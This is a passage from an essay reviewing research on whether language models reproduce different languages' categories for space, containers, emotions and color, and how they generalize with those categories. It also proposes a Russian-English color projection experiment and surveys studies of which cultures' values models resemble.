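The English convention fitted best in all three languages, and Lee and colleagues are concerned that English may dominate the others. This is the clearest sign in any of these domains of a model carrying an English convention into another language, but it should be treated with caution. Random answers scored about 46 in a fuller English version of the test, so the model's answers in Tamil and Hausa were not much better than guesses. GPT-4o also did poorly in English when the question explicitly asked it to take another viewpoint. It may have used the viewer's perspective in the English way because it couldn't handle any other perspective.

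The choice of objects matters too. The Tamil and Hausa conventions apply to objects with no front of their own, such as balls, while the multilingual test followed a set-up with cars, chairs and other objects that have one. Hausa speakers sometimes accept the English reading, although they generally prefer their own.

Lee and colleagues left out compass directions because these are rarely ambiguous, so their test doesn't cover the system that differs most from English. Nobody seems to have published a newer test that does. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may well do better.

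### Bottles, jars and boxes

English speakers call both wine and perfume containers "bottles", but French speakers usually call a wine bottle a *bouteille* and a perfume bottle a *flacon*. In 1999 the psychologist Barbara Malt and her colleagues found that speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese judged the similarity of household containers in much the same way but grouped them quite differently by name.

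*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) uses a larger dataset, in which 32 Dutch speakers, 30 French speakers and 30 speakers of both languages named 192 pictures of containers. Another 65 Dutch speakers sorted the pictures into piles by their overall qualities. The piles serve the same purpose as CIELAB does for color, because they show which containers people find similar without relying on names.

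Only Dutch speakers did the sorting, so the comparison assumes that French speakers would have made similar piles. Earlier research supports this assumption, having found only minor differences in perceived similarity between speakers of different languages. Containers are therefore the closest of the four domains to color, because speakers largely agree on which objects are similar but their languages draw different boundaries between them. Unlike colors, containers are also named for their use. The participants had to ignore the contents, so the names they gave may have depended more on appearance than everyday names do.

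Nobody seems to have tested whether language models name containers differently in different languages. Researchers could do this fairly easily by showing a model the 192 pictures, asking for names in Dutch and in French, and comparing its groupings with those of speakers, as they do with color chips. *Everybody Likes to Sleep* (Kučerová and List, 2025) links 17 sets of object-naming data from 30 languages, which researchers could also use. Those sets would be less useful for finding boundaries, because a model can name a typical bottle correctly in every language and still divide bottles from jars differently than speakers do.

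### Emotions

Tahitian has no direct word for "sadness", according to research cited in *CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). Unlike with a missing kinship word, it isn't clear what a missing emotion word would refer to. Psychologists often describe emotions by *valence* (how pleasant they are) and *arousal* (how intense or activating they are). But Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) point out in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* that researchers disagree about which emotions are basic, and even about whether being depressed is a kind of being sad.

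The main comparison of emotion words across languages is a 2019 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues, whose title reports "both cultural variation and universal structure" in their meanings. Jung and colleagues cite it for the finding that emotion words correspond less well across languages than words in other domains.

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, looked at how models arrange 271 emotion words in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They took the distances from each word to the others and correlated them between English and each other language. They did this for separate models trained on one language each and for XLM-RoBERTa, which was trained on many:

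| Language compared with English | Separate models | One multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 |

The multilingual model's English words stayed close to those of the English-only model (0.76), while the other three languages matched their own single-language models much less well (0.32 to 0.38). This suggests that as the languages moved closer together, most of the change was in the other three rather than in English. However, the word list favors English, because Havaldar and colleagues started with 271 English words and machine-translated them. The Chinese list had only 210 different words and could not include Chinese emotion words without an English equivalent.

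They also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how one would feel in 19 situations, such as guests keeping their shoes on in one's home. They indicated the relevant culture either with an English sentence like "You live in China" or by the language of the question. Fluent speakers rated the answers in Chinese and Japanese as less appropriate than the English answers for the same countries.

The study had only two raters per language, and one of its published examples may reflect a translation problem. When asked in Japanese about confronting a friend at the friend's home, GPT-4 answered that it would be fun. But the Japanese verb in the question can also mean facing an opponent in a game, where that answer makes sense.

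Belay and colleagues followed this up with 400 situations and at least five people from each of six countries, who labeled each situation with joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or no particular emotion. The most common answers in two countries agreed between 29% of the time (Germany and India) and 55% (for example, Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates). The researchers then asked models to predict the answers, naming the country in the prompt. These are GPT-4's results:

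| Country | Correct when asked in English | Correct when asked in a local language |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 64% | 65% (Spanish) |
| Germany | 51% | 50% (German) |
| United Arab Emirates | 55% | 48% (Arabic) |
| India | 40% | 40% (Hindi) |
| Ethiopia | 54% | 29% (Amharic) |

Asking in the local language did not improve accuracy, and in Amharic reduced it a great deal. When the prompt didn't name the country, accuracy in the local languages fell (by 21 points for GPT-4 in Hindi). GPT-4 also gave much the same answers for every country. For example, it predicted anger at an arranged marriage in all six, while people in four of them mostly chose no particular emotion.

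This is good evidence that prompting a model in a language does not reliably produce the attitudes of that language's speakers. It is weaker evidence about emotion categories, because everyone had to choose from the same six labels. The test therefore compares how people in each country react, not how their languages divide up feelings.

Jung and colleagues come closer to testing the categories. They studied models trained only on Korean and English, using a list of emotion adjectives that included 19 Korean words with no single-word equivalent in English and 27 English words with none in Korean. For each word, they measured how similar its vector was to the nearest word vector in the other language. This similarity was usually lower for words without an equivalent. A simple classifier trained on these scores identified 18 of the 19 Korean words and 26 of the 27 English ones, but it also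 flagged a fair number of words that do have equivalents.

So these models don't simply merge a Korean emotion word with the closest English one. But a word might also lack a close neighbor because it is rare and the model has learned it badly. The result would be more convincing if the comparison had included equally rare words that have translations.

Other research points to an emotional structure shared across languages. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, examined 26 emotion categories inside a Gemma and a Llama model and found that valence and arousal organize them in both English and Chinese. They used the same 26 categories for both languages, so they were unlikely to find a category that exists in only one language. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) cites earlier evidence that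 these two dimensions can be recovered, at least in part, across languages including Polish and English.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) acknowledges that its emotion words, texts and human ratings are all English, a common limitation in this research. The ratings come from 300 people in the 1970s. English data can show that a model arranges emotions as English speakers would, but they can't detect a Korean category that they don't include.

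### Does a shared world make categories agree?

*Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) found less agreement between languages on concepts to do with nature and motion, such as animals and landscapes, than on concepts to do with society and culture. The study covered 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. For each language, it ranked pairs of concepts by the similarity of their vectors in two multilingual models, then correlated the rankings between languages. The average correlations for society and culture were 0.13 and 0.08 in the two models, compared with 0.08 and 0.02 for nature and motion. One might have expected the opposite, since people everywhere can see things like animals and landscapes.

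That is the reverse of the expected order, but all the correlations are tiny. The models saw each word without a sentence, and much of the variation between languages here may be noise. Wang and colleagues also chose the groups themselves. They put color in the social group with numbers, tools and time, and kinship in a group with body parts, so the results provide little evidence about either color or kinship alone. The researchers predict that people's judgments will show the same pattern, but nobody has checked this yet.

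A 2020 study by Bill Thompson and colleagues found that words for numbers and quantities correspond better across languages than words for natural kinds and common actions. People can't see the number four the way they see green, but numbers have a strict order that every counting system has to follow. So a domain's own structure, as well as perception, can keep categories similar across languages.

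People with different vocabularies largely agree about which containers look alike, as they do with colors, so perception gives a common reference for comparing their words. For spatial relations it does so only partly. Everyone can see how a ring fits a finger, but languages differ in whether tightness matters more than support, and in whether "behind" depends on the way a chair faces, the viewer's position or compass directions. For kinship, the common reference is birth and marriage, which identify each relative but leave communities much freedom in grouping them. For emotions, it may include pleasantness and intensity, but there is no agreed account of what else the words distinguish.

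This affects what a test of a model can establish. If a model calls a father's elder brother *chacha*, a Hindi speaker with a family tree can identify the mistake. If it arranges Chinese emotion words the same way as English ones, it may have lost a Chinese distinction, or the two languages may be alike there. Only new data from Chinese speakers can show which.

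## From naming a category to generalizing with it

When GPT-4 names colors in Russian, it separates dark blue (*siniy*) from light blue (*goluboy*), but that doesn't show that it generalizes with those categories. Suppose a model learns that three dark blue tiles cracked in the frost. It could call all three *siniy* and still expect every blue tile to crack, including light ones. It could also call them "blue" in English but expect only dark blue tiles to crack. Its naming map would be the same either way, because the map shows only which word the model uses for each color.

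### Goodman's rule in two languages

Goodman's rule for choosing between generalizations applies only when they conflict, and a Russian generalization may not conflict with its English counterpart. Suppose every berry of some species so far has been dark blue. A Russian speaker may conclude that all such berries are *siniy*, and an English speaker that they are all blue. If everything *siniy* is also blue, which is at least nearly true, the Russian conclusion entails the English one. Goodman doesn't count two generalizations as conflicting if one follows from the other, so a bilingual person could accept both. The Russian conclusion is stronger than the English one because it rules out light blue berries.

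A narrower color category makes a prediction about a tile's color stronger, but it makes a generalization about tiles of that color weaker. "All blue tiles crack in frost" implies "All *siniy* tiles crack in frost", but not the reverse. Three cracked dark blue tiles support both generalizations, and Goodman's rule allows both. It also allows "All tiles crack in frost", which has the same three instances and no counterexample.

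Categories that overlap, such as English "green" and the Berinmo word centered near yellow, behave differently:

| Kind of generalization | *Siniy* and "blue" (one inside the other) | "Green" and the Berinmo word (overlapping) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a color: "All these berries are ..." | No conflict; the narrower word makes the stronger claim | Conflict over berries that only one word fits |
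| Predicting from a color: "All ... tiles crack" | No conflict; the broader word makes the stronger claim | No conflict; both predict cracking, but for different tiles |

Only one of the four cells contains a conflict, and there the rule's answer depends on whose record of projection counts. In the other three the rule gives no answer, but the speakers could still form different expectations. After safely eating a few yellowish green leaves, an English speaker may then try deep green ones, while a Berinmo speaker may try yellow ones.

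The difference between English and Russian is also one of degree. English speakers can pick out roughly the *siniy* class by saying "dark blue", but they have presumably projected it less often than Russian speakers have. Goodman thought that hypotheses could be more or less projectible, depending initially on how entrenched their predicates are. Probabilities are a convenient way to represent these degrees.

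### Three dark blue tiles

The following calculation is an illustration, not an experimental result. In the naming data that Marjieh and colleagues collected, Russian speakers used *siniy* (dark blue) for 29 color chips and *goluboy* (light blue) for 26. Imagine one tile in each of these 55 colors. A fault in the glaze affects either the 29 *siniy* tiles or all 55. Someone picks a faulty tile at random three times, putting it back each time, and all three picks are dark blue. How likely is it that a light blue tile is faulty too?

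If only the *siniy* tiles are faulty, the chance of picking any particular one of them is 1/29 each time. If all the blue tiles are faulty, it is 1/55. The three picks are therefore (55/29)³, or about 6.8, times as probable if the fault is limited to *siniy* tiles. Intuitively, if light blue tiles were faulty as well, it would be something of a coincidence that none of them turned up. By Bayes' rule,

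*P*(light blue tile is faulty) = *P*(all) / (*P*(all) + 6.8 × *P*(*siniy* only))

where *P*(all) and *P*(*siniy* only) are the probabilities before any tiles are picked. If both start at 0.5, the answer is about 0.13. If "*siniy* only" starts at 0.05 and "all" at 0.95, it is about 0.74. The same calculation for other numbers of tiles gives:

| Faulty dark blue tiles picked | Light blue tile faulty, if *siniy* starts at 0.5 | Light blue tile faulty, if *siniy* starts at 0.05 |
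|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The starting probability plays roughly the role that entrenchment plays for Goodman. A person who has often generalized about *siniy* things might start at 0.5, and a person who has rarely treated dark blue as a class of its own might start at 0.05, though nobody has measured either figure. After seeing the same three tiles, the two people expect opposite things, even though their color vision is the same. After ten tiles they nearly agree. So if a community's categories affect projection, the effect should be easiest to find when people or models have seen only a few examples.

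The result also depends on how the person picked the tiles. Suppose they chose three dark blue tiles without knowing which tiles were faulty, and then found the fault in all three. Both hypotheses predict this equally well, so the factor of 6.8 no longer applies and the answer stays at its starting value, 0.5 or 0.95.

A model may also draw the boundary in a different place. GPT-4 used *siniy* for 18 chips and *goluboy* for 33. With those counts, the answers after three tiles are about 0.04 and 0.46, so a model could project differently from Russian speakers simply because its *siniy* is narrower.

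The reasoner might also use no categories at all and expect less of a light blue tile because it looks less like the ones picked, a third possibility that the example leaves out. An experiment has to distinguish this from the effect of a category boundary.

### Shape, material and grammar

Most of the evidence that language or culture affects projection in people comes from studies of objects. English speakers can count candles directly ("one candle"), but to count wax they need a unit ("one lump of wax"). In Yucatec Maya, an indigenous language of Mexico, every noun works more like "wax". The ordinary word for a candle, *kib'*, means something closer to "wax", and speakers count candles with an expression that amounts to "one long thin wax". If these habits of speech affect how people classify things, English speakers should attend more to an object's shape and Yucatec speakers more to its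 material.

Lucy and Gaskins (2003), in *Interaction of Language Type and Referent Type*, tested this with 12 adult speakers of each language. In one trial, they showed people a plastic comb with a handle and asked whether it was more like a wooden comb with a handle or a plastic comb without one. They also made temporary shapes out of creams, powders and similar stuff, for which English nouns work like Yucatec ones, and there they expected the groups to agree. They compared their results with the psychologist Mutsumi Imai's figures for Japanese, which rarely marks plurals and also uses special counting words. The table shows how often adults matched by material:

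| Speakers | Solid objects | Temporary shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Yucatec | 61% | 53% |
| English | 23% | 35% |
| Japanese (Imai) | 73% | 83% |
| English (Imai) | 28% | 50% |

The gap between languages is smaller for temporary shapes, as Lucy and Gaskins predicted, but it doesn't vanish. They found no statistically reliable difference between English and Yucatec speakers for these shapes, but with only 12 people per group, this is weak evidence that the groups agree.

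They also tested children. At age 7, both groups matched solid objects by material only 12% of the time. By age 9, English speakers did so 18% of the time and Yucatec speakers 42%. Lucy and Gaskins take the delay as evidence that language is responsible, because the 7-year-olds already spoke differently but did not yet classify differently. But the children had also grown up in different cultures, and culture may take as long to have an effect as grammar does. The Japanese results are a better argument, since Japan and rural Yucatán have little in common apart from this feature of their languages.

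All of these were questions about which thing is more like another, and a person can answer them without inferring anything else about the comb. In 1997, Imai and Dedre Gentner came closer to testing projection by teaching Japanese and English speakers a made-up noun for an object and asking what else it applied to. When the object was complex, both groups extended the noun to things of the same shape. When the object was simple, English speakers relied on shape more than Japanese speakers did.

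Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues, in *The origins of the shape bias*, used a similar test with children in Boston and Tsimane' children in Bolivia. Each child saw one object, heard an invented name for it, and then chose which of three other objects had the same name. One matched the example in shape, one in material and one in color:

| Children | Same shape | Same material | Same color |
|---|---|---|---|
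| United States | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| Tsimane' | 32% | 43% | 24% |

When one of the choices had nothing in common with the example, no more than 10% of the Tsimane' children picked it, so the children weren't just guessing.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues doubt that grammar explains differences like this. They cite evidence that English and Mandarin speakers distinguish objects from substances in the same way when the task involves no words, although Mandarin grammar does not mark the distinction as English grammar does. They suggest that children in industrial societies live among manufactured things that can be identified by shape, such as cups and toothbrushes, while the Tsimane' deal more with plants and other natural things. But their data can't separate the effects of environment, vocabulary and culture.

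They review a finding that people who speak both English and Mandarin extend new nouns by shape when the task is in English, but not when it is in Mandarin. Since the people are the same, their environment can't explain the difference. This is the human result closest to asking one model about the same colors in two languages. However, someone who extends a noun is partly guessing what the speaker meant by it, and bilingual people may just know that English nouns tend to group objects by shape. The finding doesn't show whether the same people would expect objects of the same shape to share a hidden property.

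### Similar categories, different inferences

Research on reasoning about animals does test hidden properties. In 1997, Alejandro López, Scott Atran and colleagues compared the Itza' Maya of Guatemala with students at the University of Michigan. Each group sorted the mammals of its own region, and the resulting family trees were broadly similar. Participants then learned that certain mammals had an unfamiliar disease and judged which others were likely to have it.

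Both groups expected similar animals to share diseases. The students also thought that a disease found in two very different mammals was more likely to affect all mammals than one found in two similar mammals, but the Itza' generally did not. The Itza' often used what they knew of where the animals live and what they eat to reason about how a disease might pass between them in the forest.

The two groups therefore had similar categories but generalized with them differently. Even if a model's color categories matched those of Russian speakers exactly, it might not reason with them as Russian speakers do. Comparing the Itza' with the students can't isolate the influence of language, because the two groups also differed in schooling and knowledge of wild animals.

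### Teaching a model that robins can dax

Psychologists call this kind of test *property induction*. They usually choose a property that participants know nothing about, so that the answers depend only on how they relate the things that might have it. Researchers can give language models the same test.

In *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) trained BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model, ALBERT, to classify sentences such as "a cat has fur" as true or false. They then trained each model a little further on a sentence with an invented property, such as "a robin can dax", until it classified the sentence as true, and measured the probability it assigned to other animals being able to dax. They drew the animals from a set of 152 and repeated the test with one to five example animals and eight invented properties.

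All three models projected the property more strongly within a category, such as from robins to other birds, than outside it. Much of this effect could come from the initial training sentences, in which birds share more properties with one another than with mammals. So Misra and colleagues picked six animals whose listed properties overlap more with another category than with their own, such as the dolphin, which shares many properties with fish. The models still projected the property more strongly to the animal's own category.

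This resembles the way zoologists classify Quine's marsupial mouse. The cause in models may be simple, since English writers often state outright that dolphins are mammals. Text contains far fewer such statements about color categories, because few writers in Russian or any other language say that dark blue things have anything else in common.

Later studies tested models without training them on the property. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova et al., 2026) cites two of them. Simon Han and co-workers (2024) found broadly humanlike patterns in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Juan Diego Rodriguez and co-workers (2025) found that category membership and similarity both help to explain what models infer. These studies used real animals and objects, so the researchers couldn't know what the models had already read about them.

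### Categories that nobody names

Sobotka and colleagues avoided that problem by making up eight things, with names like "bisder" and "ruper", and arranging them in a family tree with three levels. Each branch had two invented properties that everything on it shared, so the closest pairs shared six properties, the next closest four and the rest two. They mixed sentences that stated these facts but never mentioned the categories into the ordinary training text of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2.

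They then taught the models one more property of the bisder and checked whether the models extended it to the ruper, its closest relative. For comparison, they taught one new property for each of the six more distant things. Their score was:

advantage = average of [log *P*(bisder's property | ruper) − mean of log *P*(distant thing's property | ruper)]

*P* is the probability that the model assigns to a property as the continuation of a sentence about the ruper, and the average is over twelve phrasings of the sentence. The score is positive if the model extends a close relative's property to the ruper more readily than a distant relative's.

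The models did so, but the difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues left the shared properties out of the training text. So the models' projections came from the shared properties described in the text, with no category name involved. This fits Goodman's view that the class becomes entrenched, not the word.

It also suggests what a model would need to project *siniy*. A model could learn to treat dark blue and light blue objects as separate groups if Russian writers say different things about them, but it would have less evidence for doing so if they only use different names. Sobotka and colleagues point out that a category label is formally just one more shared property. The word *siniy* would then have some influence, but it might have little compared with everything that people say about blue things in general. This is an inference from experiments with eight invented things,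 and nobody has tested it on colors.

In another experiment, the researchers taught models one grouping of the things and then a conflicting one. The models gradually lost the old grouping and learned the new one less well than models that had never seen the old one. English and Russian color categories might interfere with each other in the same way. But a multilingual model reads both languages during the same training, and unlike the models in this experiment, it can use the language of a sentence as a clue to which grouping applies.

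A grouping in the prompt could also override one from training. As the researchers added more examples that implied a different tree, the models began to generalize according to that tree. A test of Russian categories should therefore not reveal any color words or groupings in the question.

The results on model size suggest that newer models won't necessarily do better. With the same amount of invented text, larger models memorized the facts faster but extended them along the tree less strongly. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models are under less pressure to compress the facts into categories, though they didn't test whether more text would close the gap. Larger models usually did better at English color naming, so naming skill and the tendency to project by category may not increase together.

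### Has anyone varied the language?

A sentence's phrasing does affect how far models extend a property. Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, told models that "all bears", "some bears" or just "bears" have an invented property, then asked whether a particular bear has it. Children and adults extend the property most readily after "all", less after plain "bears", and least after "some". The models showed the same order, both when they saw a picture of the bear and when the question only mentioned "my bear".

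Only two of the original ten models reached this test. The others failed earlier checks of whether they could reliably recognize the animals and understand "all" and "some". Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge that they used only English and call for research in more languages.

Other researchers have varied the language but haven't tested property induction. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) compares how models process sentences about cause and effect in Chinese and English, and reports that they internalize patterns specific to each language. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) gave models tasks on which East Asian and Western people tend to differ. Models prompted in Chinese put more objects into a landscape than models prompted in English (10.7 against 8.9 on average), as research on people would predict. But on a task about how concepts relate to each other, the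 prompt language didn't have the expected effect.

Researchers also study how models that accept images extend new words. In *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), people and models rate whether an invented name for one object fits others. The paper also reviews evidence that models differ in whether they rely on shape or texture, and that language input can change how much they rely on each. A similar experiment in English and Japanese would be a natural follow-up to Imai and Gentner's.

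Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model projects a property differently when the question is in a language with different categories. For color, a comparable test on people is missing too. Winawer and colleagues timed how quickly Russian speakers tell two blues apart, but did not test whether the distinction makes them less likely to assume that something true of a dark blue thing is also true of a light blue one.

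### The missing experiment

The experiment needs a dark blue example, which is *siniy*, and two other blues equally far from it in CIELAB, one *siniy* and the other *goluboy*. The researcher tells the model, in Russian or in English, that a tile with the example's color contains an invented substance, and asks whether a tile in one of the other colors contains it too. The colors appear as web color codes, so the question includes no color words.

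The model's answer gives a probability of "yes" and a probability of "no", and the logarithm of their ratio is the *log odds* of "yes". For each language, the researcher calculates:

boundary effect = log odds for the *siniy* tile − log odds for the *goluboy* tile

If the model projects by similarity alone, this should be close to zero, because both tiles are equally far from the example. CIELAB distances are only approximate, so one blue might still seem closer to the example for reasons unrelated to Russian. Subtracting the English boundary effect from the Russian one removes any such advantage that is the same in both languages. The possible outcomes are:

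| Boundary effect in Russian | Boundary effect in English | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Near zero | The model projects with the categories of the language of the question |
| Large | Equally large | It uses the same boundary in both languages, or the CIELAB distances are misleading |
| Near zero | Near zero | It projects by similarity, or with a broad blue category in both languages |

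A large effect in Russian alone could have other causes. For example, a model might be more cautious in Russian about anything that differs from the example. To check this, the researcher should include pairs of colors that both languages treat the same way, such as a red and a yellow, which have different names in both, and two greens, which share a name in both. Lucy and Gaskins argue for the same approach with people, since a pattern of agreement and disagreement across items is more informative than a single overall difference. Vietnamese would provide the reverse case. Its word *xanh* covers both green and blue, so the effect at the green-blue boundary should be larger in English.

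The researcher also needs to know where the model places the category boundary, which for GPT-4 was slightly different from where Russian speakers place it. The safest choice would be to use only colors that the model and Russian speakers name alike.

The wording needs as much care as the colors. Russian has no articles, so a sentence about tiles in general can look the same as one about particular tiles, and Padmanabhan's results show that this difference matters. Describing one numbered tile at a time avoids the problem. The invented substance needs a name that means nothing in either language and has the same number of tokens in each. Generating names at random doesn't guarantee this. One that Sobotka and colleagues generated from English, "cokol", resembles the Czech word for falcon, which is nearly the same in Russian.

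The property also has to be one that could plausibly go with color. A sensible model should not connect a tile's color with its price, so containing a particular pigment is a better choice. The question should say how the example tiles were selected, since the answers in the worked example were quite different depending on this. The number of examples should vary from one to about six.

A null result would mean little unless the model can pass two easier tests. It should answer yes-or-no questions accurately in both languages, and it should generalize with a category taught in the prompt. If it fails even with a taught category, it can't do the task, so its failure isn't evidence about Russian categories.

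Marjieh and colleagues found that CIELAB coordinates hurt GPT-4's color naming but not its similarity judgments, which suggests another check. When the model gets these coordinates, the boundary effect should shrink if it comes from categories and persist if it comes from similarity.

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and they may do it in English even when the question is in Russian. The researcher could run the test with and without this step, and could also state the fact in one language and ask the question in the other. People who speak only Russian and people who speak only English should take the same test. If the Russian speakers don't project *siniy* either, a model that doesn't generalize along the boundary would match them.

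Even a clear result on existing models wouldn't show what in the training text produced it. To find out, researchers would have to train small models on texts that differ only in their passages about color. One text could use two invented words for dark and light blue things but otherwise never distinguish them. Another could also include generalizations that use those words, for example that all the dark ones dissolve in water. A third could use a single word for both. The researchers would then teach each model a new property of one dark blue thing and test which other things it applies the property to.

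If two names alone limit the spread, then learning how a community names colors already teaches a model something about how to generalize. If only the text with generalizations has this effect, the result would be much closer to Goodman's claim that a class becomes entrenched when people project it, not merely when they mention it. Real uses of a word are hard to sort into mentions and projections, but in an experiment like this the researchers themselves write every sentence about the invented categories.

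## Which community's categories a model carries

Nobody seems to have tested whether a model projects differently in different languages, so the evidence about whose categories it has is indirect. Researchers have looked at how models name things, estimated which languages the models learned from, and compared the models' survey answers with those of people in many countries. The results don't all favor the same community.

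### Speakers of the language of the question

A model might have many sets of categories and use the one that matches the language of the question. The best evidence for this is GPT-4's color maps. Given the same color codes, GPT-4 used different words for light and dark blue in Russian and one word for green and blue in Vietnamese.

That evidence covers only naming, and other answers follow the language of the question much less reliably. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested three models on ten personal dilemmas in seven languages and compared their responses with the values reported by people in ten countries in the World Values Survey, a large international survey of attitudes. In English, all three models were more individualist overall than the survey respondents. Asking in a country's own language made Claude less individualist and Gemini more so, and left GPT-5.4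 about the same. If models adopted the outlook of a language's speakers when questioned in that language, all three should have moved in the same direction.

Different communities can also share a language. Americans and Britons both speak English, and people speak Spanish in Madrid, Montevideo and Manhattan. Even a model that perfectly matched its categories to the language of the question would still have to use one community's categories or mix those of several.

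### English speakers

The case that models carry English speakers' categories rests on how much of the training text is in English. Most developers draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) report in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* that English accounts for 42.1% of the archive's pages but 18.5% of the world's speakers, while Chinese accounts for 5.6% of pages and 14.3% of speakers. English has a similar share of websites, at 49.5% on 15 August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026).

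Training text is more English than the web. Developers rarely publish the exact mixture, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it. They had each model write 100,000 passages with no prompt beyond the marker that opens a text, and a program identified the language of each passage. These are some of their estimates, with a sample of Common Crawl for comparison:

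| Source | English | Chinese | Russian | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | 4.1% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Sarashina 2.2 | 73.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 21.3% | 0.4% |

Takase and Honda estimate that Sarashina's training data is almost three-quarters English, even though its developers included an unusually large amount of Japanese. They checked their method on Llama 2, whose developers had published its language mixture. The estimated and published rankings of languages had a Kendall's tau of 0.77 for one size of the model and 0.80 for another. This is better evidence for the order of the languages than for the exact percentages.

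A small share can still be a lot of text, which is a problem for this argument. Wilson and colleagues put the training text of Llama 3.1 at about 15 trillion tokens. If 0.4% of that was Russian, the model was trained on about 60 billion tokens of Russian, more than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Another result from Takase and Honda suggests that the amount of training in a language may matter more than its share of the total. They compared models with different amounts of Japanese training. Scores on math and general academic questions translated into Japanese rose with the total amount of training in all languages, while scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the amount of training in Japanese. In both cases, each doubling added about the same gain. The data scatter a good deal around these trends, and nobody has done the same comparison for color. But if color categories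 follow the same pattern as cultural knowledge, a model's grasp of *siniy* depends on how much Russian it was trained on, and trillions of tokens of English do it little harm.

English should then matter most when a model has read little of the language in question, or when the task doesn't indicate a language, as in sorting pictures. Lee and colleagues found that the English sense of "behind" fitted GPT-4o's answers best even in Hausa, which may be an example of the first case.

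### Whose survey answers models resemble

A model may also have absorbed the outlook of the societies that produced most of its training text, whichever language it is using. The best-known evidence comes from *Which Humans?*, in which Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT the World Values Survey's questions 1,000 times each. They treated GPT as one more nation and compared its answers on 262 items with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations.

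GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that includes Canada, New Zealand, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. They were farthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Atari and colleagues also compared 49 nations by their cultural distance from the United States. The greater that distance, the less GPT's answers resembled the nation's average answers, with a correlation of −0.70. They describe GPT as "WEIRD", psychologists' abbreviation for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic.

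They think the likely cause is that people in such societies wrote most of the training text. The resemblance was greater for nations where more people use the internet (a correlation of 0.69), but it correlated more strongly with income per person and general development (0.85 each). Internet use, income and development are so closely related that these correlations can't show which of them matters.

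Most of the survey is about attitudes, and someone can share Dutch attitudes to religion without sharing Dutch color categories. A second test in *Which Humans?* is closer to categories. People see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and pick the two that go together. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo and hair are connected through use. People in WEIRD societies choose the category pair more often than people elsewhere. Atari and colleagues gave GPT 20 such triads and found its choices closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The choice of relation could well affect projection. A person who learns that hair contains some chemical might look for it next in beards if they group by category, or in shampoo if they group by use.

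Later work mostly finds the same resemblance to Western populations. Atari told MacAndrew, in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026), that newer models and a Spanish translation of the questions left the results largely unchanged. Spanish is a mild test, though, because Uruguay, where it is the main language, was already one of the two nations closest to GPT. Tao and colleagues' *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), later extended to GPT-4o, placed successive GPT models on a two-dimensional map of national values and found them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models answering as a "typical person" land among the Catholic European countries, and that their answers vary much less than those of real respondents.

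The sharpest criticism concerns precision. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test of Tao and colleagues with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They asked each question in 30 wordings that differed in tone and in how they described the respondent, and repeated one wording ten times. Then they calculated:

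noise-to-signal ratio = (variation across repeats + variation across wordings) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 scorable combinations of model and question. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model 2.4 units across the map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. One such map is therefore not enough to conclude that one model is more Swedish than another.

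However, the ratio's denominator is the variation between models, so it will be high whenever the models give nearly the same answers. This would be true even if they all answered like Swedes, so the ratio does not count against the broader finding. Nguyen and Ahmad themselves found that all ten models they could place were in the half of the map associated with self-expression, where the Western countries are.

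They also doubt that training text explains the pattern, partly because the Chinese-made Qwen2.5 models are in that half too. But Takase and Honda estimate that Qwen2.5's training text is 77.7% English and 16.2% Chinese, so the models' position is roughly what the explanation predicts. An Arabic model, AceGPT, would have been a better test, but it would not answer the question about national pride, so it has no position on the map. All the prompts were in English.

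*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that researchers compare answers one question at a time and ignore how answers to different questions are related. A model could match a country's average on every question while combining the answers in a way that hardly anyone there would.

### People who write online

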